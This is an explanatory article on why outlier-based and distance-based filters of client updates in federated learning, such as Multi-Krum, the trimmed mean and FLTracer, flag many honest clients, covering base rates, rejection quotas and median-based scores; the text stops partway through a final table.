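# Why outlier rejection and distance filtering of client updates raise so many false alerts in federated learning

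## How a server filters client updates, and what counts as a false alert

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, such as phones, hospitals and banks, are called clients, and a central server coordinates them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but private. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, listed Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's QuickType among the products that relied on the method.

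The server cannot check the clients' data because it never sees them. A client can send a harmful update to damage the shared model. Many defences try to catch such updates by discarding any that look unusual, but they also discard many honest ones. A false alert is an honest client's update that a defence flags as malicious in a given round.

### One training round

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current global model, which is in effect a long list of numbers called parameters, to some of the clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the error on that data. The client update is the difference between the resulting local model and the global model the client received. Each client returns either its local model or just the update, and the server averages what the clients return to produce the next global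 model.

If G is the global model and Lᵢ the local model of client i, the update is θᵢ = Lᵢ − G. With n clients in the round, the new global model is G + (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n. McMahan and colleagues weight the average by the amount of data, so a client with 600 examples counts twice as much as one with 300. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's production system, and in its pseudocode the client reports how much data it trained on. The server has to trust that figure too.

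The distance between a client's local model and the global model is the length of the client's update. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the server broadcasts (2.0, 1.0). A client trains and returns (2.3, 1.4). Its update is the difference, (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 by Pythagoras. Real models have far more parameters (one of the small digit recognisers that McMahan and colleagues trained had 199,210), but the distance is calculated the same way.

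The server can see the length and direction of each update and compare it with the others. It cannot see the client's data or whether the client ran the training program it was given. Sometimes the server sees only the sum of the updates, as under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that Avent and colleagues describe. This helps privacy but makes it harder to filter updates one by one. The filters discussed here need a server that can read each update.

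Poisoning means corrupting the global model by manipulating training data or updates. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's general accuracy, in the worst case until the model is useless. A backdoor leaves general accuracy largely intact and changes the output only for inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a backdoored image classifier might label every green car a bird but otherwise work normally. In both cases, the server can examine only the update.

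### Two kinds of filter, one assumption

Single-round outlier detection compares the updates from one round with each other. A simple version takes the median of all the updates, parameter by parameter, measures each update's distance from it, and flags any update that is, say, three times the typical distance away for that round.

In distance-based filtering, the server compares each local model with a reference point, most simply the global model. It sets a limit, say 5 units, and flags any local model that lies further away. FLTrust, which *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses as an example of its type of defence, has a different reference point. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives less trust to clients whose updates do not resemble the result. Clipping is a milder measure that shortens an overlong update to the limit and keeps it, so it raises no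 alerts.

The two families can disagree completely. Suppose nine clients each move the model 1 unit in roughly the same direction and a tenth client moves it 1 unit the opposite way. The distance filter passes all ten because each update is only 1 unit long, but the outlier detector flags the tenth. If all ten clients instead move the model 6 units in the same direction, the distance filter flags all of them and the outlier detector flags none.

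Both families assume that honest updates lie close together, or close to the reference point, and that malicious ones lie apart from them, but either part of this assumption can be wrong.

*GShield* (2025), which proposes its own defence, criticises existing ones for relying on fairly homogeneous clients, when honest updates in realistic settings vary widely. Such settings are usually called non-IID, from "independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues describe the IID case as one where the training examples are distributed to clients at random, so the model's error on each client's data would on average equal its error on all the data. In the non-IID case, the clients' datasets do not come from one common distribution, and the error on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error on all the data. Real clients are non-IID almost by definition, since each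 phone holds one user's data. For example, Avent and colleagues note that photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos.

The assumption that malicious updates stand out fails when attackers take care. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences, traces how the attacks developed. Early attackers sent random noise, or flipped the sign of every number in the update so that the model moved backwards. Robust statistics can largely handle both. Later attackers compute an update that stays close to the honest ones. In the MinMax attack, the attacker pushes the malicious update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping its distance from every honest update no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates. If the server flags clients by the distance to their furthest neighbour, any cutoff tight enough to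 catch this attacker also catches at least two honest clients, the pair that lie furthest apart. The attacker can also push the update further when the honest updates are more spread out.

Client drift is different from concept drift. Client drift is the divergence of local models during a round of training. Every client starts from the same global model, but each training step moves its copy towards whatever fits that client's own examples. This happens even if no client's data changes, and the next broadcast returns every participating client to a common starting point. Concept drift is a real change over time in a client's data, or in the relation between inputs and labels. One of the *FLTracer* experiments imitates it with driving images. The clients train on daytime images for 200 rounds, then add dusk images, and after another 100 rounds add night images. Avent and colleagues use "concept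 drift" for a difference between clients in what the same label looks like, but in machine learning the term generally refers to change over time. McMahan and colleagues left concept drift out of their experiments by giving each client a fixed dataset, though they noted that clients in a deployed system add and delete data.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose 100 clients take part in a round and 10 of them are malicious. A filter flags 36 updates, with these invented but not unusual results:

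| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious updates that the filter flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest updates that it flags, 27 out of 90, or 30%. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious, 9 out of 36, or 25%.

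TPR and FPR are each calculated from one row of the table, so neither depends on how many attackers there are. Precision is calculated from the "Flagged" column, which includes both rows, so it depends on the base rate, the share of all participating clients that are malicious. A paper that reports only TPR and FPR therefore does not show how many of the filter's alerts would be false in a deployment with a different number of attackers.

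All of these figures count updates in a round. The effect of a false alert on the client depends on what the server does next. The mild response is to leave the update out of this round's average, and the client may return in a later round. Zhang and colleagues designed *FLTracer* this way, so its verdicts hold only for the current round. The harsh response is to expel the client, so that one mistaken verdict permanently loses that client's data. Some designs avoid exclusion. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes one that tracks each client's training error over the rounds and limits the effect of suspect clients without removing them.

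How a server can respond depends on the setting. When the clients are a few dozen organisations, the server can expel one, because it knows each by name and most of them take part in every round. It usually cannot expel a phone. According to Avent and colleagues, a phone-scale system works without client identifiers, and any one phone will probably take part only once in the training of a given model. Skipping a phone's update is therefore more serious than it looks, because a phone that loses its only turn contributes nothing to that model.

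How often do such filters go wrong in practice? Zhang and colleagues measured three of them for *FLTracer*, on non-IID data, against a range of untargeted and backdoor attacks. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours, DnC discards those that stand out most along the main direction of variation, and FLAME clusters updates by the direction in which they point. The averages were as follows (the tests of FLAME covered backdoors only, since that is what it is for):

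| Filter | TPR, untargeted | FPR, untargeted | TPR, backdoor | FPR, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 31.8% | 32.5% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| DnC | 74.2% | 22.7% | 85.9% | 18.3% |
| FLAME | – | – | 47.7% | 29.3% |

Against untargeted attacks, Multi-Krum flagged honest updates slightly more often than malicious ones. These results call for some caution because they come from a paper that introduces a competing detector. The experimenters changed Multi-Krum's setting to discard fewer honest updates, but they tuned DnC to catch as many attackers as possible, which probably raised its false alerts.

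The filters work well against some attacks. Almost every detector catches an attacker who multiplies a malicious update by up to ten to dominate the average, so Zhang and colleagues left that attack out of their backdoor results. When attackers sent plain random noise in a test on a dataset of handwritten characters, DnC flagged every malicious update and no honest ones.

A filter that catches most malicious updates can still flag many honest ones. The HAR dataset contains smartphone motion recordings from 30 people, each of whom served as a client. In one backdoor test on it, Multi-Krum caught 99% of the malicious updates but also flagged 25% of the honest ones. Some of these false positives are built in, because Multi-Krum discards a preset number of updates every round. FLAME has no preset number, but in the same test it flagged 32% of the honest updates and caught fewer than 29% of the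 malicious ones.

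## Why most alerts are false when attackers are rare

In the invented round of 100 clients above, 10 clients were malicious and 25% of the filter's alerts were correct. With only one malicious client, the same filter would have flagged about 30 honest clients and probably the malicious one too. Its precision would have dropped to about 3%, with the same TPR and FPR.

### Precision and the base rate

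Let p be the base rate, T the TPR and F the FPR. Of N updates, pN are malicious, and the filter flags pTN of these. The other (1 − p)N are honest, and the filter flags (1 − p)FN of those. Precision is the malicious share of all flagged updates, and N cancels out:

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Even a good detector has low precision when p is small. FLTracer, which compares clients with each other and with their own earlier updates, did far better than the three filters in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues tested it on non-IID data in 57 combinations of attack, dataset and model, and it averaged a TPR of 96.88% and an FPR of 2.67%. At those rates, 100,000 updates would produce the following alerts:

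| Malicious share | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,376 | 2,136 | 90% |
| 10% | 9,688 | 2,403 | 80% |
| 1% | 969 | 2,643 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 2,667 | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 2,670 | 0.4% |

As attackers become rarer, the number of correct alerts falls, but the number of false alerts hardly changes because nearly all clients are honest in every row.

An alert multiplies the odds that a client is malicious by T/F, which is about 36 for FLTracer. That raises odds of 1 to 4 to 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 28. FLTracer's false alerts outnumber its correct ones when fewer than about 2.7% of clients are malicious. FLAME's average rates against backdoors give a multiplier of only 1.6, so if 1% of clients are malicious, a client that FLAME flags has a 1.6% chance of being malicious.

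Catching more attackers barely improves precision. If FLTracer caught every attacker, its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would rise from 3.5% to 3.6%. For half of its alerts to be correct at that base rate, it would need an FPR of about 0.1%, which is about 28 times lower than the FPR Zhang and colleagues measured.

These calculations assume that T and F stay the same as attackers become rarer, which may not be true. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested with 10% to 40% of clients malicious, and a filter that compares clients with each other may behave differently when nearly all of them are honest. The rates also depend on the data. In one backdoor test where each client held images of only one class, FLTracer had an FPR of 7.67% and a TPR of 94%. At a base rate of 1%, those rates would give a precision of 11%.

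### The base-rate fallacy

Computer security researchers faced this problem before federated learning existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes it in programs that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. The paper starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test detects 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags 9,999 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

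Axelsson then imagines a small office network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and flags one harmless event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alerts are correct. If it flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alerts are correct. He concluded that such a detector is limited more by its false alarm rate than by its ability to recognise attacks. In the published results he reviewed, anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than would be acceptable in his example.

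Axelsson worried that a security officer would soon ignore the alerts. A federated server typically acts on its alerts automatically, so there may be no officer to notice that most are false. Alerts are also hard to check without access to the client's data.

The description of FLTracer contains an example of the fallacy. FLTracer scores several features of each update by their distance from the round's median, divided by a robust measure of the spread. For normally distributed values, one unit of this score equals one standard deviation. FLTracer treats a score above 2.5 as anomalous, and Zhang and colleagues write that a client with such a score has a 99.38% probability of being malicious.

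If honest clients' values follow a normal curve, 99.38% of honest clients fall below a cutoff set 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. FLTracer's score ignores the direction of the deviation, so honest clients can exceed the cutoff on either side, and 1.24% of them will. That percentage is the probability that an honest client is flagged, which is an FPR. The probability that a flagged client is malicious cannot be calculated from the normal curve alone, because it also depends on p and T.

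If this test caught every attacker, the probability that a flagged client is malicious would be 95% when 20% of clients are malicious, 45% when 1% are, and 7% when 0.1% are. The probability would reach 99.38% only if two-thirds of all clients were malicious, but Zhang and colleagues designed FLTracer for settings where at most half are.

The normal-curve figure fits the experiments reasonably well when read as an FPR. FLTracer applies this test to three features and flags the client if any exceeds the cutoff. If the three results were independent, about 3.7% of honest clients would fail at least one, close to the measured average of 2.67%. The misreading does not affect FLTracer's measured results, since 2.5 is only a cutoff, but it matters if an operator believes the 99.38% and expels clients after a single flag.

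### How many clients are malicious

Estimates of the share of malicious clients in real systems are far below the shares used in most experiments. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found that earlier work on untargeted poisoning had made 20% to 50% of clients malicious, usually in federations of 50 to 100 clients. For systems with thousands to billions of devices, they argue for at most 0.1% if the attacker only tampers with the data on a device, and at most 0.01% if the attacker manipulates the update directly, because this requires breaking into the device.

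The argument that attackers are rare is mainly about cost. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. At an assumed price of $25 a phone, that would cost over $6 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

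The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions with specialists rather than counts of real attackers. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard. The limits also rest on the assumption that the operator can keep out fake clients, and Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) show in *Fake or Compromised?* how much the limits depend on it.

A fake client is far cheaper than a compromised real one, since one computer can simulate many phones. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a compromised device costs $1 and that one device in 100 has the target app. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients must therefore buy 10,000 compromised devices for $10,000, while 100 fake clients cost $100. For $300, the attacker can have three compromised clients and 97 fake ones, and use data from the three to generate realistic data for the rest.

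They simulated these attacks on an image classifier with 1,000 clients, where the server took the median of the updates. With 20% of clients malicious, an attack that used only compromised clients cost $20,000 and cut accuracy to 10.6%. One that mixed real and fake clients cost $300 and cut accuracy to 11.7%. These prices are assumptions, and the attack gets more expensive as the federation grows, because an attacker facing a million honest clients would need 250,000 fake ones to make up 20%. A 20% share is plausible in a small system with weak registration checks, but not in Gboard.

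In a federation of ten hospitals, a single malicious member makes up 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, consider direct manipulation of updates unlikely in federations of organisations, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. If none of the ten hospitals is malicious, every alert is false, no matter how good the detector is.

Most recent experiments still use high shares of malicious clients. *FIDELIS* (2025) tests its detector with 25% of clients malicious and its final model with 5% to 45%. *XFED* (2026) goes down to 1% in a simulation with 10,000 clients, but that is ten times the higher of the two limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) again lists high attacker shares among the field's unrealistic assumptions. The shares usually stay below 50% because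 many defences need an honest majority, an assumption that *FedNIA* (2025) states explicitly.

Testing with a high share of malicious clients makes sense because it shows researchers how a defence copes with the worst case, and because attacks do more measurable harm when there are more attackers. When *XFED* tested its attack against a defence called SignGuard, the impact score rose from 22 with 5% of clients malicious to 73 with 20%.

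Random selection can also fill a round with a high share of attackers. *DROP* (2025) models the number of malicious clients in a round as binomial, like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin. Suppose 1% of all clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round. About one round in ten will include at least one attacker, making at least 10% of that round's clients malicious. If 20% of all clients are malicious, attackers will make up at least half of those picked in about one round in 30. A defence that works only when 1% of clients are malicious would fail in such rounds.

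Precision measured when 20% of clients are attackers still doesn't predict precision when 0.1% are. The average already includes the occasional round with many attackers, and the formula holds over the whole of training with the overall base rate.

A filter with low precision can still be useful. At a base rate of 0.1%, FLTracer would remove 97 of the 100 malicious updates in every 100,000, along with 2,667 honest ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm the malicious updates would do. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured such harm on a handwritten character task, using plain averaging and no defence. Poisoned data on 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and direct manipulation of updates by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%. The second loss is serious enough to justify some defence, but they also found that clipping overlong updates protected the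 model about as well as more elaborate defences. Clipping raises no alerts, so when attackers are this rare, a server may get most of the protection without any.

### Flags over many rounds

FLTracer's average FPR of 2.67% applies to one round, and a client that takes part in many rounds runs the risk each time. If the rounds were independent, an honest client would get through k rounds without a flag with probability (1 − F)ᵏ, where F is the FPR. For 100 rounds, this is 0.9733¹⁰⁰, or about 7%. The chance of at least one flag would pass 50% after 26 rounds and reach about 93% after 100. A hospital that takes part in every round could easily reach 100 rounds, while a phone that takes part only once has a 2.67% chance of being flagged.

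But the rounds are not independent, because a client with unusual data tends to send an unusual update every time, so the filter flags the same honest clients repeatedly. Suppose that 5% of honest clients have unusual data and that the filter flags 40% of their updates, but only 0.7% of everyone else's. The overall FPR is still about 2.67%. After 100 rounds, about 53% of honest clients have at least one flag, compared with 93% if the rounds were independent. But each unusual client has about 40 flags, and together these clients account for three-quarters of all false alerts.

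This also weakens an obvious remedy, waiting for several flags before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer networks, because acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. If a client's flags were independent, a short wait would make the evidence much more reliable. At a base rate of 0.1%, a client that FLTracer flagged in its first round would have a 3.5% chance of being malicious, rising to 57% after flags in its first two rounds and 98% after flags in its first three.

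With the unusual clients in the example, the chance that a flagged client is an attacker is only about 10% after two flags and 22% after three. Nearly four in five clients flagged in all three rounds would still be honest.

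## Rules that reject a fixed number of clients every round

For most filters, only an experiment can show the false positive rate, but if a rule rejects the same number of clients every round, simple arithmetic gives a minimum rate in advance. The best-known rules of this type are Krum and Multi-Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017 to protect against Byzantine clients. A Byzantine client may send the server anything, through malice or malfunction.

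### Krum, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and median

Before the server can run Krum on n updates, it has to assume a number of attackers, a. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, describe the rule, which works as follows:

1. The server measures the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the n − a − 2 updates that lie closest and adds up the squared distances to them. This sum is the update's score. (Papers differ slightly on how many neighbours to count and whether to square the distances.)
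3. It applies the update with the lowest score to the global model and discards all the others.

Multi-Krum uses the same scores but averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter and the server assumes one attacker. Each score then covers 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 neighbours:

| Client | Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.10 |
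| B | 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.13 |
| D | 1.6 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 0.34 |
| E | 5.0 | 1.6 and 1.3 | 25.25 |

Krum would use B's update alone. Multi-Krum, set to keep three, would average A, B and C and reject D and E. E's score is 74 times D's, but both rules use only the ranking of the scores. If E had sent 1.4, all five updates would lie within 0.6 of each other, and Multi-Krum would still reject two of them, A and D.

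The trimmed mean applies the same idea to one parameter at a time. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' values, discards the c largest and the c smallest, and averages the rest. The median is the extreme case, keeping only the middle value, or the middle two if the number of clients is even. In the example, the plain average is 2.0, the trimmed mean with c = 1 is 1.33 and the median is 1.3. If E sent 500, the plain average would rise to 101 and the other two would not change.

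The trimmed mean and the median discard a fixed number of client values for every parameter. They can discard a client's value for one parameter and keep its value for the next, so they produce no list of rejected clients.

### A limit on influence

These rules were designed to limit how far attackers can move the global model. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which introduced the trimmed mean and the median to this field, is motivated by the fact that a single faulty machine can skew a plain average by any amount. Its goal is to find algorithms that provably withstand such machines, which does not require the server to identify the faulty ones.

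The server tries to estimate the average of the honest updates, which it cannot calculate. The usual guarantee is that the squared distance between the rule's output and this average never exceeds a fixed multiple of the honest updates' variance (their mean squared distance from that average). Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum has such a guarantee, nine years after the rule was introduced.

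A construction in one of their proofs shows that a rule can meet the guarantee and still reject only honest clients. Take ten clients and a one-parameter model. Two clients send −1, six send 0 and two send 0.99. Multi-Krum, set to reject two, rejects the pair at −1 because they are slightly further from the six in the middle than the pair at 0.99 are. If the pair at 0.99 are the attackers, the rule has accepted both attackers and rejected two honest clients. Its output is about 0.25 and the honest average is −0.25, so the squared error is about 1.3 times the honest variance. Bareilles and colleagues prove a bound of 4.4 times the honest variance for this case, so the rule still meets the guarantee. No rule could identify the attackers from these numbers alone, because the ten updates would be the same if the pair at −1 were malicious.

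It is still fair to calculate a TPR and an FPR for Multi-Krum, because it accepts or rejects whole updates, and rejecting an honest one leaves that client's data out of the round, whatever the rule's purpose. But a rejection should not count as evidence against a client, because the rule rejects just as many clients when all of them are honest. Zhang and colleagues, who score Multi-Krum as a detector, attribute its poor results on non-IID data to its guaranteeing only that training converges. Calculating these rates makes little sense for Krum, which rejects all but one client, or for the trimmed mean and the median, which do not reject whole updates.

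### The false alerts that a quota forces

Suppose n clients take part in a round, m of them are malicious, and the rule rejects k. Of the rejected clients, m × TPR are malicious, so the other k − m × TPR must be honest. Dividing by the number of honest clients gives the false positive rate:

FPR = (k − m × TPR) / (n − m)

When nobody attacks, m is zero and the FPR is k/n. With ten clients and a quota of four, the possible results are:

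| Attackers present | Attackers caught | Honest clients rejected | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 0 | – | 4 of 10 | 40% |

If a rule must reject four of ten clients and only two are attackers, even perfect detection gives an FPR of 25%, because the rule still has to reject two of the eight honest clients. It rejects one more honest client for each attacker it misses. Under a fixed quota, the FPR therefore falls as the TPR rises, whereas a filter with an adjustable cutoff usually raises more false alerts when the operator sets it to catch more attackers.

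The formula also works for the trimmed mean, with parameter values in place of clients and k = 2c. With ten clients and c = 2, the server discards four values for every parameter. Even if both malicious values are among the four, the server also discards two of the eight honest values, or 25%.

A fixed quota limits precision, the share of rejected updates that are malicious. Precision can never exceed the number of malicious updates divided by the number of rejections. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks ten clients per round, 1,000 rounds will include about ten malicious updates. A quota of four rejects 4,000 updates in that time, so at most about 0.25% of the rejections can be correct, however well the rule ranks the updates.

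The number of clients rejected each round depends on the version of the rule. The table below compares four versions for ten clients and two attackers, when the server has assumed the right number of attackers. The last column gives the largest squared error that Bareilles and colleagues' proof allows, as a multiple of the honest variance.

| Version | Kept | Rejected | Lowest possible FPR | Error bound |
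|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 9 | 87.5% | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, original setting | 4 | 6 | 50% | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, as Zhang and colleagues set it | 6 | 4 | 25% | 6.2 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping n − a updates | 8 | 2 | 0% | 4.4 |

The table gives upper bounds, so the true worst case may be better. But in this analysis, rejecting more clients than the assumed number of attackers weakens the guarantee and adds false alerts.

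### Multi-Krum in the FLTracer experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested Multi-Krum against 11 untargeted attacks on three combinations of dataset and model. The datasets were handwritten characters and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the attacks ran from the first round. They also tested it against four or five backdoor attacks on each of five combinations, using CIFAR-10, traffic signs, the HAR motion recordings and driving images. The backdoor attacks ran from round 200, when the model had largely finished learning.

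Three of the untargeted attacks are simple: random noise, flipped signs and false labels. In the other eight, several attackers cooperate to calculate an update that does damage but resembles honest updates. The server picked 20 clients per round for these eight attacks and 10 for everything else.

The experimenters gave Multi-Krum the true number of attackers, which a real server would not know. The original setting keeps n − 2m − 2 updates, while their milder one keeps n − m − 2, so the rule rejected m + 2 clients every round:

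| Attacks | Clients | Malicious | Rejected | FPR with perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple untargeted | 10 | 2 | 4 | 25% |
| Cooperative untargeted | 20 | 4 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Most backdoors | 10 | 1 | 3 | 22.2% |
| HAR and most distributed backdoors | 10 | 2 | 4 | 25% |

Applied to the published TPRs, the quota formula gives nearly all of the published FPRs to the last decimal place. The HAR results fit only if there are two attackers per round, and one result on driving images fits only if there is one, although the paper's list of settings suggests otherwise. The clear exception is a false-label attack on CIFAR-10, with a TPR of 82% and an FPR of 14.25%. Rejecting four clients every round would have given an FPR of 29.5%.

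Multi-Krum had an average FPR of 25.37% against backdoors. A perfect detector with the same rejection quotas would have had an FPR of 23.0%, so nearly all of these false alerts came from the two extra rejections per round. The FPR is therefore a poor measure of how well Multi-Krum tells backdoored updates from honest ones. Its average TPR of 83% is a better measure, since rejecting clients at random would have caught only 33% of the attackers.

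Against untargeted attacks, Multi-Krum's FPR averaged 32.49%. Perfect detection would still have given 15.9%, because the quotas were larger than the number of attackers. These extra rejections therefore explain about half of the false alerts. The rest occurred because Multi-Krum missed some attackers and rejected honest clients instead to fill the quota. Random rejection with the same quotas would have averaged 32.7% for both TPR and FPR, almost the same as Multi-Krum's averages, so Multi-Krum detected untargeted attacks no better than chance.

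The eight cooperative attacks explain this result. Rejecting six of 20 clients at random catches 30% of attackers on average, but Multi-Krum never caught more than 25% in 24 tests against these attacks. In the worst test, which used CIFAR-10 and an attack designed specifically against Multi-Krum, the TPR was 1% and the FPR was 37.25%. At those rates, 596 of the 600 rejections over 100 rounds fall on honest clients. Krum's scoring probably helps attackers who cooperate, because if several of them send nearly the same update, each has very close neighbours, which lowers its score.

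### Guessing the number of attackers

A real server has to guess how many attackers it faces. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, examined what happens when the guess is too low or too high. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, of whom either none or four were malicious and sent random noise. The server used the trimmed mean and discarded as many values at each end as it assumed attackers. When the clients' data differed strongly, the classifier reached these accuracies:

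| Assumed attackers | Accuracy with no attackers | Accuracy with four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 43.7% |

Chance accuracy with ten classes is 10%, so underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined the model, because the noise that the server failed to trim dominated the average. Overestimating by three lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. An operator who fears an attack therefore has good reason to guess high and discard more honest values in every round. If nobody attacks, a guess of four attackers lowers accuracy by 17 points. The loss depends heavily on the data. When the clients' data were nearly alike, even a guess of seven lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points.

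When the guessed number of attackers was four or more, the model in the table did better with attackers than without them, probably because the server rejects a fixed number of values either way. At a guess of four, it discards eight of the 16 values for each parameter. If four attackers send large noise, about four of the discarded values are malicious, so the server loses about a third of the honest ones. With no attackers, it loses half. When the clients' data were more alike, the model did better without attackers, presumably because losing four clients' data then mattered more than the trimming.

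Chen and colleagues also prove that some loss is unavoidable. If a rule can withstand a attackers and m are present, with m no greater than a, its worst-case squared error is at least a/(n − m − a) times the honest variance. For example, 16 clients might all be honest, with 12 sending 0 and four sending −1. A rule that can withstand four attackers has to return exactly 0, ignoring the four honest clients that sent −1, because the other 12 agree completely and those four might all be malicious. The true average is −0.25, so the squared error is a third of the variance, which matches the formula for a = 4 and m = 0.

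Yang, Shi and Li (2025) had already studied the case with no attackers in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*. They proved that a rule's worst-case error in this case grows with the number of attackers it can withstand, and that this tradeoff also limits how closely training can approach the best model. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of these results, the trimmed mean has the smallest worst-case error possible for a rule with its tolerance when nobody attacks. The median has no setting for the number of attackers, and its error bound equals that of a trimmed mean set to the highest number it can withstand. With 16 clients, that number is seven, and the bound is 7/9 of the variance instead of 1/3.

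Fang and colleagues want a defence to perform about as well as plain averaging when there are no malicious clients. A fixed quota makes this difficult when attackers are rare, because the server has to set the quota high enough for the rounds in which they appear. In the earlier example with 1% of clients malicious, about nine rounds in ten contained no attacker. A quota of one would be enough for almost all of the other rounds, but it would also reject an honest client in every round without an attacker.

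Having no rejection quota may be better against some attacks. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves that when attackers can only put false labels on their training data and the clients' data differ enough, plain averaging withstands the attack better than the leading robust rules.

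## Outlier tests and clustering within a single round

Unlike Multi-Krum, many single-round filters let the number of rejections vary. They measure how widely the round's updates are spread and flag those that lie far out relative to that spread, so they can flag none in a round without outliers. But the cutoff still depends on the clients' own updates, so an honest client can be flagged merely for being unusual in that round.

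### Scores based on the median

FLTracer uses a common version of this test. The server first reduces each update, or one feature of it, to a single number. It does this with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the updates vary most and records each client's position along it. If zᵢ is the number for client i, the test then works as follows:

1. The server takes the median m of all the numbers.
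2. It measures each client's distance from the median, |zᵢ − m|. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
3. It gives each client the score |zᵢ − m| / (1.4826 × MAD).
4. It flags every client with a score above 2.5.

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. The server uses the MAD because a few extreme values would inflate a directly calculated standard deviation and hide the attackers who sent them. The MAD stays usable as long as attackers are a minority.

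The five clients in the Multi-Krum example sent 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 5.0. The median is 1.3 and the MAD is 0.3. Client E, which sent 5.0, scores 8.3, and client D, which sent 1.6, scores 0.7. The test rejects only E, whereas Multi-Krum also rejected D. If E had sent 1.4, the highest score would be 1.01 and the test would reject nobody.

Now suppose that E is honest and sends 2.5. Its score is 2.7, so the test flags it. If all five updates were a hundred times smaller, they would lie within 0.015 of each other, but the test would still flag E. The scores would not change, because dividing by the MAD cancels the scale. The cutoff distance therefore shrinks as honest clients' updates get closer together.

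### False alerts without an attack

If honest clients' numbers follow a normal curve, a cutoff of 2.5 flags 1.24% of them, even if they differ very little. With 100 honest clients and no attacker, the test flags at least one client in about 71% of rounds (1 − 0.9876¹⁰⁰). Flagging any client that fails at least one of several tests raises the rate. Four independent tests would flag about 4.9% of honest clients and produce a false alert in 99% of rounds with 100 clients.

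FLTracer combines four features in this way, though it uses a more elaborate test for the fourth. Zhang and colleagues also ran it with no attackers, so that every alert was false:

| Feature | Honest clients flagged, similar data | Honest clients flagged, differing data |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the values in the update | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Rank of each value among the clients | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Final, classifying layer | 0.6% | 3.0% |
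| Earlier layers | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 4.5% | 8.0% |

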